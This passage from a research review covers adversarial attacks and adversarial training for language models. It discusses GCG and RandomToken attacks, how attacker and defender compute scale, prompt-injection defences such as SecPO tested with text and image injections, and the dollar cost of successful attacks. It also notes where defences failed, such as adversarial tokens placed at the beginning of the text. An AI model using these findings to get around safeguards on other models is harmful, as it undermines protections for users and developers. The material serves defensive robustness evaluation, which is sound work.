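Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On IMDB, a short GCG attack succeeded on nearly 100% of reviews against the smallest Pythia model and fewer than 20% against the largest. On the spam task, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

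More attack computation raised the success rate smoothly. If p is the success rate and C is the computation, the results roughly follow

log(p / (1 − p)) = a · log C + b,

where a and b depend on the model, the task and the attack. For example, if a is 0.5, an attacker who uses 100 times as much computation increases the odds of success tenfold. This would raise a success rate of 1% to about 9%.

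For adversarial training, the developers attacked the models with GCG, using 8 steps per example at first and increasing to 64. They trained small models for up to 60 rounds and the largest for five, to keep computation similar. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness but more FLOPs, because each round took much more computation.

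Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed on 2% of inputs after different amounts of adversarial training. The results for each model form a roughly straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. If the line's slope is s, doubling the computation used for adversarial training multiplies the computation the attacker needs by about 2ˢ.

The slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains when both sides double their computation. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, the developer would have to use four times as much computation to make the attacker use twice as much. The slope was even lower when the attacker used a new attack or put the adversarial text in a different place.

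When developers spent the same fraction of pretraining computation on adversarial training, larger models took a larger fraction of their pretraining computation to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. They are extrapolating from models with at most about 12 billion parameters, and developers would have to keep increasing both model size and adversarial training.

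The slope compares growth rates, so we cannot use it to work out which side uses more compute in total. The developer trains the model once, while an attacker using GCG in this way has to run a new search for every input. An attacker who needs only one success can use much more compute per input than one who wants thousands.

The result also depends on the developer using GCG to search for attacks. Howe and colleagues note that attacks on a model's internal representations use less computation and might change the slope. The latent adversarial training that He and colleagues tested on the same kind of classifiers used far less computation per training step. But they did not match total computation between methods or measure how the attacker's requirement grew with the amount of training, so we don't know whether the slope improves.

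The effect of model size also depends on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that a larger model increases the compute needed for GCG much more than for simple templates. A defence that gains the advantage against one attack may therefore still lag behind another.

### Test with more queries than in training

Adversarial training can make a search slower without removing the mistakes it looks for. Suppose model A makes every successful search take ten times as many queries as before, while model B removes half of the mistakes. Their attack success rates might look like this:

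| Queries allowed | Original model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| 2,000 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 60% | 60% | 30% |

A looks more robust than B when the attack search is limited to 200 queries, but at 20,000 queries it is no more robust than the original model. If the training searches also stopped at 200 queries, the model could score well on a 200-query test just by making its mistakes take slightly more than 200 queries to find.

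Researchers should test at the training budget and at several larger ones, ideally increasing the budget until the attack's success rate stops rising. Howe and colleagues trained against at most 64 GCG steps and tested with 128, and the robustness carried over at every model size. SecPO trained on the best of 240 attempts and was tested against up to 800. PATCHER's simulated attacks took 300 steps, while the standard test attack took 2,000.

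PATCHER also gives a theoretical reason why the gap matters. Training follows a gradient computed after the simulated attack, but the developer wants the gradient after the real one. Under some smoothness assumptions, the upper limit on the error grows with the difference in steps between the two attacks. A longer simulated attack lowers this limit, but the limit does not show how much robustness the extra steps will add.

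A model that only slows attackers can still be useful if they can make few queries. The developer of a service that blocks accounts after 100 suspicious requests may reasonably prefer model A. Attackers face no such limit when a model's weights are public.

### Test with attacks that training did not use

A larger budget for the same attack will not reveal mistakes that the attack cannot find. In Pan and Yao's results, LIET beat PGD training with weight averaging under 10-step PGD, 56.7% to 55.1%, but PGD training was slightly ahead under AutoAttack, so the ranking depended on the attack used.

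A weak attack can also find something that a strong one misses. He and colleagues tested their Qwen classifiers with GCG and with RandomToken, which repeatedly adds ten random tokens to the text:

| Training method | GCG success | RandomToken success |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | 35% | 3% |
| LAT with pruned copy and small correction | 26% | 38% |

The second method looks better against GCG but much worse against RandomToken. He and colleagues suggest that random tokens exploited the classifier's tendency to label negative reviews as positive, which GCG did not fully expose.

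Howe and colleagues varied both the search and the position of the adversarial text. Models trained against GCG at the end of the text also became more robust to BEAST, a weaker attack that adds text in the same place. When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When it inserted them at the beginning, no model size was reliably protected, a weakness that would have been missed if every test had put the adversarial tokens at the end.

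The choice of training attack affects small and large models differently. After training against RandomToken, GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models gained less robustness. A developer who tested a low-compute training attack only on small models might therefore overestimate how much it would help a full-size model.

Some held-out attacks should be designed specifically against the defence being tested, because an attack that is merely new to the model is a weaker test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that attacks adapted to a defence can usually break it, even when it has stopped nearly all earlier attacks.

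Chen and colleagues tested a larger change by writing the injected instructions on images, although SecPO had trained Qwen only on injections in text. The attack failed against this model in every test with up to 1,600 attempts, but succeeded against the Meta-SecAlign version in 77% to 100% of cases, depending on the attacker's goal. This is good evidence that SecPO's training carried over to images, though a better-adapted attack might still succeed.

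### The attacker's cost as a measure of robustness

Two models may both fail eventually, but one may take far more work to attack. Measuring the work needed for a successful attack captures this difference, and increasing that work can be a reasonable goal for a defence when the attacker has little to gain. Howe and colleagues measure this work using a 2% threshold, and Ehghaghi and colleagues use a 50% threshold.

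The result depends on which success rate is chosen as the threshold. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and tried the resulting prompts on a Qwen model with 8 billion. The success rate reached 15% of requests, and further GCG steps did not raise it. By their measure, the search budget needed to reach 50% was therefore infinite, although an attacker could reach 15% with a very small one. Reporting the budget needed for several success rates would show both facts.

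Averages can also hide types of requests for which attacks need little computation. Safety training increased the computation needed to attack Qwen3 4B with templates overall, but attackers gained more success per unit of computation than before on requests about cybercrime, illegal activities, and chemical and biological weapons. A developer would especially want attacks to need more computation for these requests.

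The main weakness of measuring search budgets in dollars is that attacks get cheaper while the defended model stays the same. Chen and colleagues reported that successful attacks on the SecPO version of Qwen cost $34.90 on average, which works out at about 15 cents per attempt. The median was lower, at $13.20, because a few expensive attacks raised the average. Counting failed searches, each success took roughly 8,600 attempts, which would cost about $1,300 at 15 cents each.

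The same attempts would cost about $27 with the cheaper attacker and judge models that Chen and colleagues later used, if those models attack equally well. The cost per successful attack would then fall by a factor of nearly 50 without any change to the defence.

Counting attempts or FLOPs avoids this problem with prices, but a better search can reduce those counts too. An attacker can also find one prompt that works on many inputs, which lowers the average search effort per input. Comparing two defences against the same attack on the same date is more reliable than treating the effort needed to break either one as a lasting property of the model.

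The search budget an attack needs also depends on which models will help generate it. Chen and colleagues observed that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse to construct prompt injections, but Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still do. They suggest that defenders could gain an advantage if developers gave them authorised access to stronger attack generators while attackers had to use weaker ones. That advantage would shrink whenever a stronger model without those refusals became available, so developers would need to measure the required budget again as new attacker models appear.
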